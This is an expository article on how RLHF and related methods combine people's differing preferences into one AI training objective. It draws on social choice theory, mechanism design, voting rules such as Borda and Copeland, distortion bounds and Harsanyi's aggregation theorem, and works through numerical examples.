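# Combining Stakeholders' Private Values into One AI Training Objective

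## The objective, the people it serves and what they keep private

A training objective is the quantity that training makes an AI model maximise. For the language models behind chatbots and AI agents, part of that objective comes from people's judgements. A developer collects opinions on the model's outputs, and training makes the kinds of output people favoured more likely. But people disagree about outputs. Some users want blunt answers and others want careful ones, and an answer can harm someone who has never used the model. Training one model towards one objective settles these disagreements, whether or not anyone has considered how to settle them.

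Two branches of economics deal with this kind of problem. Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's preferences into one collective decision. Mechanism design studies how to reach a good decision when the people concerned know things that the decision-maker does not, and might gain by misstating them. Researchers have recently applied both to AI training. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) made the case for social choice in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, after a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers, among other things, newer work on people who report their preferences strategically.

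### From preference labels to a trained model

The best-known way to train a model on people's judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a developer learns a reward from people's preferences and trains the model to earn a high reward. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used RLHF to train its model GPT-3 to follow instructions. Contractors first wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate reward model to predict which output a contractor would prefer. Last, the language model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and the researchers adjusted the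 language model to raise its scores. This last step used no human labels, so what the contractors cared about could affect it only through the reward model and the language model's earlier training on their example answers.

The usual link between a label and a reward is a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ and $y'$ for two answers to it, and $r(x,y)$ for the number that the reward model gives to answer $y$. The Bradley–Terry model is the assumption that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability

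$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)}+e^{r(x,y')}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give even odds. A gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. To train the reward model the developer runs this backwards and looks for the rewards under which the actual labels would have been most probable. That comes to minimising

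$$-\sum \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+})-r(x,y^{-})\big)$$

over all labelled pairs, where $y^{+}$ is the answer that the annotator chose and $y^{-}$ the one they rejected. Suppose annotators chose one answer over another three times out of four. The gap that fits that pair best, taken alone, is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that only differences matter: add the same constant to every reward and every probability stays where it was. A reward of 2 therefore means nothing by itself, and no amount of this data will reveal a zero point below which an answer does harm.

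With the reward in hand, the developer trains the language model, which at this stage researchers call the policy and write $\pi$. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the classical objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's answers. The second is a penalty for drifting away from $\pi_{\text{base}}$, the model as it stood before this step. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A large $\beta$ makes the penalty weak. Halpern and colleagues warn that even a small gap in reward can then shift a lot of probability from one answer to another, so a small error in the reward model can become a large one in the trained model.

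The Bradley–Terry formula fits two different situations equally well. Labels that favour an answer three times out of four could come from people who all hold the same view and sometimes make mistakes, or from a population in which three quarters firmly prefer that answer and one quarter firmly prefer the other. The standard practice is to assume the first. Halpern and colleagues describe it as treating annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. If the conflicts are real, fitting the reward amounts to combining people's preferences with a voting rule that nobody chose.

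RLHF plays a smaller role than it did in 2022. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert describes it as one part of post-training, the methods developers apply after a model has learned to predict text, alongside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. It is still in use. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which the company released in July 2026, lists preference data from reinforcement learning among the contents of the training corpus. Some developers have also replaced part of the human labelling with a second model that judges outputs against a written list of principles, an approach known as constitutional AI. As Conitzer and colleagues observe, somebody still has to decide who gets a say in the principles, so the problem of combining values shifts to the choice of principles and remains unsolved.

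### Users, annotators and affected parties

A stakeholder is anyone whose welfare the objective might count. Three groups matter here, and treating them as one causes much confusion about "human preferences".

Users contribute the prompts, and so decide which situations the model is trained on. They risk losing a tool that works for them and suffering the consequences of acting on a bad answer. Ouyang and colleagues note that OpenAI's customers were often businesses building products for other people. A business may want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which its end users may not want. These customers were also not typical of the people who use language models. OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that started with its own employees.

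Annotators contribute the labels. OpenAI's InstructGPT models used about 40 annotators, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To save money, the researchers had most comparisons labelled by only one person, so the dataset mostly doesn't show where a second person would have disagreed. The annotators worked for pay, followed instructions that the researchers had written, and could not see the setting in which anyone would read the answer. Labels produced this way mix the annotator's values with the developer's. An annotator also has little to lose from a wrong label, since people in that role do not live with the model's answers.

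Affected parties are people whom a model's outputs help or harm, though they neither use the model nor label its outputs. One example is a job applicant whose CV a model has ranked near the bottom. Affected parties contribute nothing to the data and may have the most to lose. Ouyang and colleagues suggested that, for text that mainly affects a minority group, labels from annotators in that group might count for more. This is a proposal about welfare weights, though they do not use the term, and it represents the affected group only through members who happen to be annotators.

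Conitzer and colleagues define the stakeholder population as everyone a system will affect. They discuss representative samples, elected representatives and delegation because a developer cannot question everyone, and they note that small children and animals might need someone to speak for them. One person can belong to several groups at once. For example, a nurse who labels a model's medical answers in the evening may use the same model at work, and may later be a patient whose care it affects.

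### The operator's goals and society's goals

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of alignment that differ in which of these groups the AI system serves. *Direct alignment* means that the system pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, meaning whoever creates, runs and controls it, regardless of the effects on others. *Social alignment* means that the system pursues goals consistent with society's broader goals, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

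They illustrate the difference with a social network whose owner builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement. The model does so, and political polarisation rises sharply. If the owner learns of this and carries on, the system is doing what he wants, and the failure is one of social alignment. If he is dismayed, the failure is one of direct alignment, because the goal he gave the system left out other things he cared about.

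The two differ because of externalities, which are effects on people who have neither agreed to them nor been compensated. Social alignment requires an operator to take the harms and benefits to other people into account, but not to remove every externality. *Aligned with Whom?* gives the example of a system that creates a great deal of value and displaces some jobs, which may well be worth having.

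This kind of welfare objective is an attempt at social alignment, but it needs more than Korinek and Balwit's working definition supplies. Because members of society often disagree, Korinek and Balwit ask an AI system to respect only the comparisons on which people generally agree, and they leave the rest to politics and governance. That seems a sensible minimum, but a developer who has to train a model now cannot leave the contested comparisons undecided, because the model will act one way or the other.

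### The two-behaviour example

The running example is a model that must be either direct or cautious. This choice is realistic, since Cai and colleagues mention users who differ over whether a model should answer controversial social questions directly or take care to avoid harm and stereotypes. Suppose 60% of people gain 0.2 if the model is direct, the other 40% gain 1 if it is cautious, and each group gains 0 otherwise.

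| | Share of people | Gain if direct | Gain if cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer direct | 60% | 0.2 | 0 |
| Prefer cautious | 40% | 0 | 1 |
| Average over everyone | | 0.12 | 0.40 |

The average gain is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 if the model is direct and 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 if it is cautious, so the cautious model raises average welfare more than three times as much. But it would lose a vote, since 60% prefer the direct model. The two methods disagree because the minority cares much more about the outcome than the majority does, and a vote ignores how much each person has at stake.

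If the 40% are annotators, the data at least includes their labels. If they are affected parties, they supply no labels, and a developer who looked only at the data might conclude that everybody likes directness. Comparing 0.12 with 0.40 is also valid only if 0.2 for one person and 1 for another are amounts of the same thing, which is a strong assumption.

### Types, welfare and mechanisms in symbols

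The people are numbered $1,\dots,n$, and $a$ is a behaviour the developer could train into the model. Person $i$'s *type*, $\theta_i$, is everything they privately know about their own values, including how strongly they hold them. The example has two types, "gains 0.2 from directness" and "gains 1 from caution". A *type profile* $\theta=(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n)$ lists everybody's type. Person $i$'s utility from behaviour $a$ is $u_i(a,\theta_i)$, a number that is higher when the behaviour suits them better.

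A developer can know the population without knowing the profile. It might be sure that 60% of people are of the first type but have no idea which ones. In the example, that would be enough to pick the behaviour with the higher average, so private information does no harm. Private information becomes a problem when the developer is unsure of the shares, or of whether the minority's stake is 1 or only 0.1, and has to ask people.

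A *social welfare function* takes everybody's utilities and returns one score for the behaviour:

$$W(a,\theta)=F\big(u_1(a,\theta_1),\dots,u_n(a,\theta_n)\big).$$

The utilitarian version adds up the utilities, and it selects caution on the numbers above. The Rawlsian version, which economists named after the philosopher John Rawls, uses the utility of the worst-off person. The behaviours tie under this version because each one gives somebody a utility of 0.

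A *welfare weight* $w_i$ is the number by which person $i$'s utility is multiplied before the utilities are added:

$$W(a,\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,u_i(a,\theta_i).$$

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for trained models, with weights that add up to one. Equal weights favour the cautious model. To reverse that, each person who prefers directness would have to count more than 3.3 times as much as each person who prefers caution (0.40 divided by 0.12). Such weights may be justified, but they would need a good reason, and writing them down at least lets others ask for it.

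A behaviour $a$ is *Pareto efficient* if no feasible behaviour $b$ makes someone better off and nobody worse off. In symbols, there is no feasible $b$ with $u_i(b,\theta_i)\ge u_i(a,\theta_i)$ for every $i$ and a strict inequality for at least one. If the model could also refuse to answer, and everybody then gained 0, refusal would not be Pareto efficient, because switching to directness would help 60% of people and hurt none. Directness and caution are both efficient, since any move from one to the other hurts somebody, so efficiency alone does not determine which to choose.

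A *mechanism* is a rule that turns people's reports into an outcome and, in some cases, payments. If $\hat\theta=(\hat\theta_1,\dots,\hat\theta_n)$ are the types that people report, which may differ from the types they have, then

$$m(\hat\theta)=\big(a(\hat\theta),\,t_1(\hat\theta),\dots,t_n(\hat\theta)\big),$$

where $a(\hat\theta)$ is the behaviour that the developer trains and $t_i(\hat\theta)$ is what person $i$ pays, with every $t_i$ equal to zero if there are no payments. Real feedback rarely takes the form of a reported type, so this may look artificial. A textbook result that *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) restates, the revelation principle, is the usual defence: if a designer can bring about some pattern of outcomes through any procedure at all, a procedure that simply asks people for their types can bring it about too.

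When a developer asks people how much they value a model's behavior, some can benefit by exaggerating. Suppose six people would each gain 0.2 from a direct model, four would each gain 1 from a cautious one, and the developer trains the model with the larger total reported gain. Honest reports give 1.2 for directness and 4 for caution. If one of the six claims a gain of 3.1, the total for directness rises to 4.1 and the developer trains the direct model. The exaggerator is better off by 0.2, and four people are worse off by 1 each. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe misreporting as an externality that one participant imposes on the others.

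The private types belong to the stakeholders, not to the AI. The developer is the designer. The model is the outcome of the mechanism and takes no part in it, and the working assumption is that training produces whatever behaviour the objective favours. Readers who know some economics may expect the AI to hold the private information. In the standard principal–agent problem, one party delegates a task to another and cannot fully observe whether the other has acted in her interest, and Korinek and Balwit put the AI system in the place of the agent. AI safety researchers likewise worry about models with goals that their developers cannot see. Other uses of mechanism design in AI divide the roles differently. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, for instance, a regulator is the designer and the companies that provide models hold the private information.

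### Three questions

A developer who wanted to choose between the direct and the cautious model on grounds of welfare would have to settle three things. The first is how to weight people's utilities, since efficiency alone permits either behaviour. The second is how to learn people's types, especially the strength of their preferences, when some people would benefit from exaggerating. The third is whether the training data can support the comparison at all, since a single label records only which of two answers somebody chose, while the welfare calculation depended on the difference between 0.2 and 1.

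The word "measurability" has two senses in answers to the last of these questions. As a scale restriction, it means that a rule may use only the features of utility numbers that carry meaning, such as their order, differences or levels. As an information restriction, it means that a rule or a weight may vary only with what the relevant party can observe or elicit.

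## What pooled preference labels add up to

When people disagree, RLHF applies the Borda count, a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. Under idealised conditions, the reward that best fits pooled labels ranks answers in the order of these scores.

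### From the Bradley–Terry fit to the Borda count

Fix one prompt. The developer draws pairs of answers at random, and $D(y)$ is the probability of drawing answer $y$. Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of labels in the whole population that favour $y$ over $z$. Suppose that labels are so plentiful that the developer knows every one of these shares, and that the reward model is *unrestricted*, meaning that it can give each answer any number without disturbing the others. The Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over the draws, is then

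$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{y,z} D(y)\,D(z)\,P(y\succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big).$$

To find the best rewards, change $r(y)$ a little and hold the other rewards still. The loss changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r(y)} = D(y)\sum_{z} D(z)\Big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)-P(y\succ z)\Big].$$

At the minimum this rate is zero for every answer, so

$$\sum_z D(z)\,P(y\succ z) \;=\; \sum_z D(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big).$$

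The left side is the Borda score of $y$, and the right side is the average win rate that the fitted rewards predict for $y$. The sum compares every answer with the same opponents, and $\sigma$ increases with its argument, so an answer with a higher reward has a higher predicted average and therefore a higher Borda score. Halpern and colleagues give this proof and trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournaments. Siththaranjan and colleagues restated the result for RLHF in 2024.

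The fit therefore gets every answer's average right, but it can get individual comparisons badly wrong. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. Counting pairwise wins gives red 7, blue 6 and green 2, so RLHF would favour red although three of the five put blue first. Solving the equations above gives rewards of about 0.31 for red, 0 for blue and −1.24 for green, which imply these win rates:

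| Comparison | Share of people who prefer the first colour | Share that the fitted rewards predict |
|---|---|---|
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

Red's average is 70% in both columns, but the fit shows red narrowly beating blue even though red actually lost narrowly.

Red does well because nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring this broad acceptability over strong support from a narrower group. That helps compromises everyone can live with, but critics complain that it also helps bland answers beat distinctive ones.

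An answer's score also depends on which answers it is compared with. Red leads blue only if green makes up more than a fifth of the answers drawn for comparison. If green is rarer, blue leads, even though people's preferences are unchanged. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes a similar point with three answers, where majorities prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. The learned reward then depends on which pairs are in the dataset. This is a practical problem for language models because they produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Procaccia and colleagues that near-copies of one answer can shift the rewards of the others. The proposed fix gives less weight to answers that have many close neighbours, but somebody must still decide when two answers count as close.

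### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

Many developers collect several labels for each comparison, keep the majority's choice and discard the rest as noise. The derivation still applies, with each $P(y\succ z)$ replaced by 1 if more than half of the annotators prefer $y$, and by 0 if fewer than half do. If every pair of answers is compared equally often, an answer's average win rate is the share of pairwise majority contests that it wins. Ranking answers by the number of these wins is called the Copeland rule.

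In the colour example blue wins two contests, red one and green none, so blue comes first. Blue is a *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. The Copeland rule always ranks a Condorcet winner first when there is one, and Borda sometimes doesn't. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, call the majority-first procedure Copeland RLHF. They prove that, given complete rankings from every annotator, it also respects any preference that all annotators share. (Blue wins all its flattened contests, so no finite reward fits it perfectly, and its lead grows for as long as training continues. The order is the same.)

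A developer can also build a voting rule into the loss. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) does this for the Copeland rule and for the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest labels. The Kemeny loss for each label is $\sigma(-\Delta/\tau)$, where $\Delta$ is the reward of the answer the annotator chose minus the reward of the one they rejected. As $\tau$ shrinks, the loss approaches 1 for each label the ranking contradicts and 0 for each label it matches, so the total approaches the number of contradicted labels.

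Their Copeland loss uses a curve that likewise levels off when the reward gap is large, with a small penalty to keep rewards finite. The proofs establish less than its name suggests. One shows that the loss favors the majority's choice on a single pair, and another holds the rewards fixed while the smoothing goes to zero. Summed over all pairs, with the smoothing and penalty close to zero, this loss also in effect counts the labels that the ranking contradicts, so it seems to lead to Kemeny's ranking rather than Copeland's. The two rankings can differ only when majority preferences form a cycle.

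### One annotator per comparison

Xiao and colleagues also prove that ordinary reward fitting always ranks a Condorcet winner first if each pair of answers has exactly one label, which they take to be normal practice. This seems to contradict the Borda result. They offer their result as an explanation of why RLHF works well even though theorists keep finding axioms that it violates.

The two results are compatible because they concern different majorities. With one label per pair, every recorded win rate is 0 or 1, and the "majority" is one person. Flattening the labels changes nothing, so Borda and Copeland coincide on the recorded data. Those records may still not match the population's majorities. Suppose a developer picks one of the five people at random for each pair of colours. Red always beats green, and blue beats each of the others with probability 0.6. Blue is the population's Condorcet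 winner, but the records make blue the winner only 36% of the time and red the winner 40% of the time. In the remaining 24%, the three labels form a cycle. If one person ranks all the answers to a prompt, as OpenAI's contractors did, the recorded winner is that person's favourite.

Training also combines the single labels, because a reward model learns from many similar prompts at once. If annotators split 60 to 40 across those prompts, a model that treats the prompts alike will fit that split. Its fitted win rates are then fractions again, so the Borda result applies. The theorem of Xiao and colleagues is therefore correct about a dataset, but it is weak evidence that RLHF follows the majority of the people whose preferences the dataset records.

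For a welfare objective, ranking the Condorcet winner first isn't always desirable anyway, since in the two-behaviour example that winner is the direct model.

### Noisy labels and strength of preference

So far we have assumed that each person always labels a given pair the same way. Real annotators are less consistent, especially when they care less about the choice. We can model this by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to each person separately, so that someone who gains $g$ more from one answer than from another chooses it with probability $\sigma(g)$. The labels then carry some information about the strength of a preference, although each label records only a choice.

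In the two-behaviour example, people who gain 0.2 from directness choose it 55% of the time, only slightly more often than a coin toss would. People who gain 1 from caution choose directness 27% of the time. The pooled share of labels for the direct model is

$$0.6\,\sigma(0.2)+0.4\,\sigma(-1) \approx 0.4375,$$

and the cautious model wins, as it should on grounds of average welfare. Now multiply everybody's utilities by ten. The cautious model's average gain is still more than three times the direct model's, but the labels change.

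| | Utilities as given | Utilities times ten |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for "direct" among the 60% | 55.0% | 88.1% |
| Labels for "direct" among the 40% | 26.9% | under 0.01% |
| Labels for "direct" overall | 43.75% | 52.85% |
| Fitted reward favours | caution, by 0.25 | directness, by 0.11 |
| Average gain favours | caution, by 0.28 | caution, by 2.8 |

The reversal comes from the shape of the logistic curve. Near zero it is almost straight, with $\sigma(z)\approx \tfrac12+\tfrac{z}{4}$, so the pooled share is roughly one half plus a quarter of the difference in average utility. For the original numbers that gives 43%, close to the exact figure. Further out, the curve flattens, so someone who already chooses caution almost every time can hardly choose it more often, while the lukewarm majority can still become more consistent. The direct model overtakes the cautious one when the multiplier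 passes about eight. If people always choose the model they prefer, the direct model gets 60% of the labels because 60% of people prefer it, regardless of how strongly.

Multiplying utilities by ten has the same effect on labels as making people ten times as consistent. Quality control measures such as clearer instructions, better training and removing annotators who contradict themselves make labels more reliable in the usual sense, but they may therefore also remove the only information in the labels about how much people care.

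Wavering is a poor measure of how strongly people care, since they also waver when they are tired or in a hurry. Suppose the 60% label carefully, as in the right-hand column, and the 40% label hastily, as in the left-hand one. The direct model then gets about 64% of the labels, more than it would in a vote, because consistent labeling affects the fit in the same way whether it comes from care in labeling or from strong preferences.

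We cannot tell from pooled labels which of these situations holds. A 52.85% share for the direct model could come from the population in the right-hand column, where caution is far better on average, or from one in which every person gains 0.11 from directness. Halpern and colleagues state the general result that populations with identical win rates can have different average welfare, even with one prompt and two answers, unless choice probabilities are a linear function of utility gaps. Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't help, but asking each person more than one question can.

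How much reinforcement learning then magnifies a gap in reward depends on $\beta$. Under the KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If the base model is direct half the time and the reward gap is 0.25 in favour of caution, the trained model is cautious 56% of the time with $\beta=1$, which matches the labels, and more than 92% of the time with $\beta=10$. In the right-hand column, the same process strengthens the wrong behaviour.

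### When everyone agrees and the reward does not

An unrestricted reward model always satisfies unanimity. If every annotator prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer has a higher Borda score and so gets a higher reward. Real reward models don't have this guarantee because they compute scores from features of the answers, so changing one answer's score also changes the scores of others.

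In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied a simple case in which the features are fixed and the reward is a weighted sum of them. They call a method Pareto optimal if it never reverses a unanimous preference. The Bradley–Terry loss fails this test. So does any other loss that can fall below its value at a reward gap of zero and is either strictly convex or both convex and never decreasing. For each such loss, there is some set of answers and annotators where everybody prefers one answer but the learned reward is higher for another. Given only those two answers, a model that maximised this reward would choose the Pareto-inefficient one.

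Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain how the original counterexample works. Each answer is described by two features, and the example starts with answers at (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). A larger group of annotators likes both features equally, while a smaller group dislikes the first and ignores the second. The two groups rank the answers in opposite orders, and the best compromise spaces the three rewards evenly. The first feature's values, 2, 1 and 0, are already evenly spaced, so the learned reward puts all its weight on that feature.

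Suppose each answer also has a near-copy, and the copy of (0, 0) is at (−0.01, 0.02). Both groups prefer this copy to the original. The larger group gains 0.02 on the second feature and loses 0.01 on the first, and the smaller group gets less of what it dislikes. But the learned reward depends almost entirely on the first feature, so it ranks the copy below the original. The two answers are so close together that the unanimous comparison hardly affects the fit, and the disputed comparisons between distant answers determine it.

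Hollender and Kraiczy argue that unanimity matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, as in constitutional AI, than when they are large groups of annotators, who rarely agree completely. With principles as voters, the failure means that an answer can be less helpful and more toxic than another and still earn a higher reward.

More flexible reward models can also violate Pareto optimality. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. Their polynomial counterexample needs more answers as the degree rises, from 8 for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. They also prove that, for linear rewards and under suitable assumptions, unanimity holds with the same loss if the comparisons point equally in all directions of the feature space and the paired answers are all the same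 distance apart. No real dataset meets these conditions, and the learned reward can still contradict a consistent majority ranking, but the result suggests that developers could reduce the problem by choosing which answers to compare. Ge and colleagues had earlier replaced the loss with a Copeland-style rule that enforces unanimity as a constraint. These theorems establish that failures exist but do not estimate how often a reward model trained on ordinary data reverses a unanimous preference.

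Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use three answers to illustrate a further difficulty with better features. Two thirds of labels favour the first answer over the second, two thirds favour the second over the third, and two thirds favour the third over the first. If the features cannot distinguish the first answer from the third, both must get the same reward, and the model predicts an even split between them when the real split is two to one. If the features distinguish all three, no set of rewards can reproduce the labels, because each majority requires a positive reward gap, but the three gaps around the cycle must add up to zero.

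Dong and colleagues prove that the excess loss of any reward splits exactly into these two parts, an *embedding loss* from not fully distinguishing between answers and an *agreement cost* from majority preferences that no single scale can fit. As features get richer, the lower bound on the embedding loss falls and, under mild assumptions, the lower bound on the agreement cost rises. In their experiments, which included data on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total was often lowest for moderately rich features. A sufficiently flexible score could ignore the extra detail in richer features, so they can't worsen the best achievable total. An optimum in the middle must therefore come from limits on the scores allowed or on how training finds them. Richer features reveal more of people's disagreement, but a single reward still can't express it.

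### Distortion and Nash learning

Pooled labels cannot identify the best answer for certain, so Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how bad the chosen answer might be, using a ratio from social choice theory. The *distortion* of a method is the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means the method could deliver as little as a fifth of the possible average utility.

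They assume that every person's utility for every answer lies between 0 and 1, and that everyone labels honestly according to their own Bradley–Terry model, choosing $y$ over $z$ with probability $\sigma(\eta\,(u(y)-u(z)))$. Here $\eta$ measures how consistently people label and is the same for everyone. They analyse one prompt at a time, as the number of labels grows without limit, and allow the policy to put any probabilities on the answers. The two-behaviour example has $\eta=1$ with the utilities as given and $\eta=10$ after the multiplication.

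Some loss is unavoidable. If each person supplies one comparison, then for some population with many possible answers no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$K(\eta)=\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}},$$

which is about 1.08 for $\eta=1$ and about 5 for $\eta=10$. The proof uses a population much like the one in the two-behaviour example. A small minority gets utility 1 from one special answer and nothing from the rest, while the majority gets a tiny utility from every answer except that one. With the right group sizes, all comparisons come out at exactly 50%. The special answer is $K(\eta)$ times as good as any other, and the labels contain no clue as to which answer it is.

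A method known as Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced, achieves this limit. It never fits a reward. It treats training as a game between two policies, in which each produces an answer and the winner is the policy whose answer more people prefer. The method looks for the policy with the best worst-case win rate:

$$\pi^\star \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

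In practice, a developer approximates this policy by training a model against opponents generated from its earlier versions. If there is a Condorcet winner and no KL penalty, the policy always gives that answer, so it would choose blue in the colour example. If majority preferences form a cycle, it randomises among the answers in the cycle. Social choice theorists call this rule maximal lotteries.

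The proof of the guarantee is short. Within the permitted range, Gölz and colleagues bound the logistic curve above and below by straight lines, which turns win rates into statements about average utility. Write $A(\pi)$ for the average utility of a policy. For any two policies,

$$P(\pi\succ\pi')-\tfrac12 \;\le\; \eta\Big(\tfrac14 A(\pi)-\ell\,A(\pi')\Big),\qquad \ell=\frac{\sigma(\eta)-\frac12}{\eta}.$$

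When $\pi$ is the Nash policy and $\pi'$ is the policy with the highest average utility, the left side is at least zero, because the Nash policy wins at least half the time against every permitted opponent, including $\pi'$. Rearranging gives a ratio of at most $\tfrac14/\ell = K(\eta)$. The corresponding argument for RLHF uses the straight-line bounds twice, so the guarantee becomes $K(\eta)^2$.

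| Method | Distortion with no limit on drift from the base model | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | at least about $\eta$ for large $\eta$, at most $K(\eta)^2$ | can grow exponentially in $\eta$, or without any bound |
| Nash learning | at most $K(\eta)$, or about $\eta/2$ for large $\eta$ | the same |

The exponential figure for RLHF comes from a case with three answers. Almost all the comparisons are between one of two minor answers and a third, popular one, so the fitted rewards mostly reflect how each minor answer fares against the popular one. The base model hardly ever gives the popular answer, and the KL limit keeps the trained model from switching to it. That leaves the two minor answers, and the trained model can end up giving the one that only a tiny fraction of people value. The unbounded figure requires the developer to draw the two answers in each pair jointly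 instead of independently.

These bounds are worst cases, and the exponential one depends on a large mismatch between the answers people compared and those the base model gives. In the textbook procedure, the base model generates the answers people compare, which should keep the mismatch small. Gölz and colleagues do not determine how bad RLHF can be without a mismatch. Their lower bound of about $\eta$ still holds in that case, so Nash learning keeps a better guarantee, by a factor of at least two when labels are very consistent.

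Nash learning's better guarantee does not help the minority in the two-behaviour example. With only two answers and no KL limit, Nash learning picks whichever gets more than half of the labels, as RLHF does. At $\eta=10$ both methods pick the direct model, which gives average welfare 3.3 times lower than the alternative. That loss is within the limit of 5, which no method can improve on.

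## Why the Pareto principle leads to a weighted sum

Even a developer that knew everybody's utilities exactly, instead of having only pooled labels, would need a rule for combining them. It could add them, multiply them or look only at the worst-off person. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) gives what is still the best-known argument for adding them, with a weight on each. It rests on the Pareto principle, the idea that a ranking of outcomes should respect whatever everybody agrees on.

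### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem is about lotteries, in which each possible outcome has a known probability. Language models fit this setting well because a model draws each answer at random from a distribution, so its policy is already a lottery over answers. The theorem has three premises.

1. Each person's preferences over lotteries obey the axioms of expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. The person can rank any two lotteries, ranks them consistently, and keeps the same preference when we mix the same third possibility into both (the *independence* axiom). A continuity axiom rules out sudden jumps.
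2. The developer's objective $W$ ranks lotteries in a way that obeys the same axioms.
3. If everybody is indifferent between two lotteries, $W$ ranks them equally. This is *Pareto Indifference*.

The axioms guarantee that we can give each outcome a number, its von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) utility, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. Write $u_i(p)$ for person $i$'s expected utility from lottery $p$, and $W(p)$ for the objective's expected value on the same kind of scale. Harsanyi's conclusion is that there are weights $w_i$ and a constant $c$, the same for every lottery, with

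$$W(p)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,u_i(p)+c .$$

To prove this, we describe each lottery by the list of everybody's expected utilities. Two lotteries with the same list leave everybody indifferent, so by Pareto Indifference they have the same $W$, and therefore $W$ depends only on the list. Suppose a coin, fair or biased, chooses between two lotteries. Each person's expected utility is then the average of their expected utilities in the two lotteries, weighted by the coin's probabilities, and $W$ is the same weighted average of its two values. A function of the list that preserves all weighted averages has to be linear plus a constant, so $W$ is a weighted sum of everybody's expected utilities plus a constant.

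Nothing so far makes the weights positive. That takes a stronger version of the Pareto principle.

| Condition | What it requires of $W$ | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto Indifference | a tie whenever everybody is indifferent | any sign |
| Semistrong Pareto | $x$ ranks at least as high as $y$ whenever everybody finds $x$ at least as good | none negative |
| Strong Pareto | the same, and $x$ ranks strictly higher if somebody strictly prefers it | all positive |

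If one lottery is better than another for one person and the same for everyone else, the difference in $W$ is that person's weight times their gain. Semistrong Pareto forbids this difference from being negative, and Strong Pareto also forbids it from being zero. The condition that such a pair of lotteries exists for each person is called Independent Prospects. *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (d'Aspremont and Mongin, 2008) points out that this condition also makes the weights unique once we fix the utility scales. Without it, several sets of weights may fit the same objective, though at least one of them will have the signs in the table.

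The two-behaviour example fails this condition as it stands. Every change from directness to caution helps one group and hurts the other, so the groups never prefer the same change and the Pareto principle never applies. Letting the model refuse to answer, which gives everybody 0, mostly solves the problem, because moving from refusal to directness affects only the 60% and moving from refusal to caution affects only the 40%. This determines each group's total weight, but not how to divide it among members with identical utilities.

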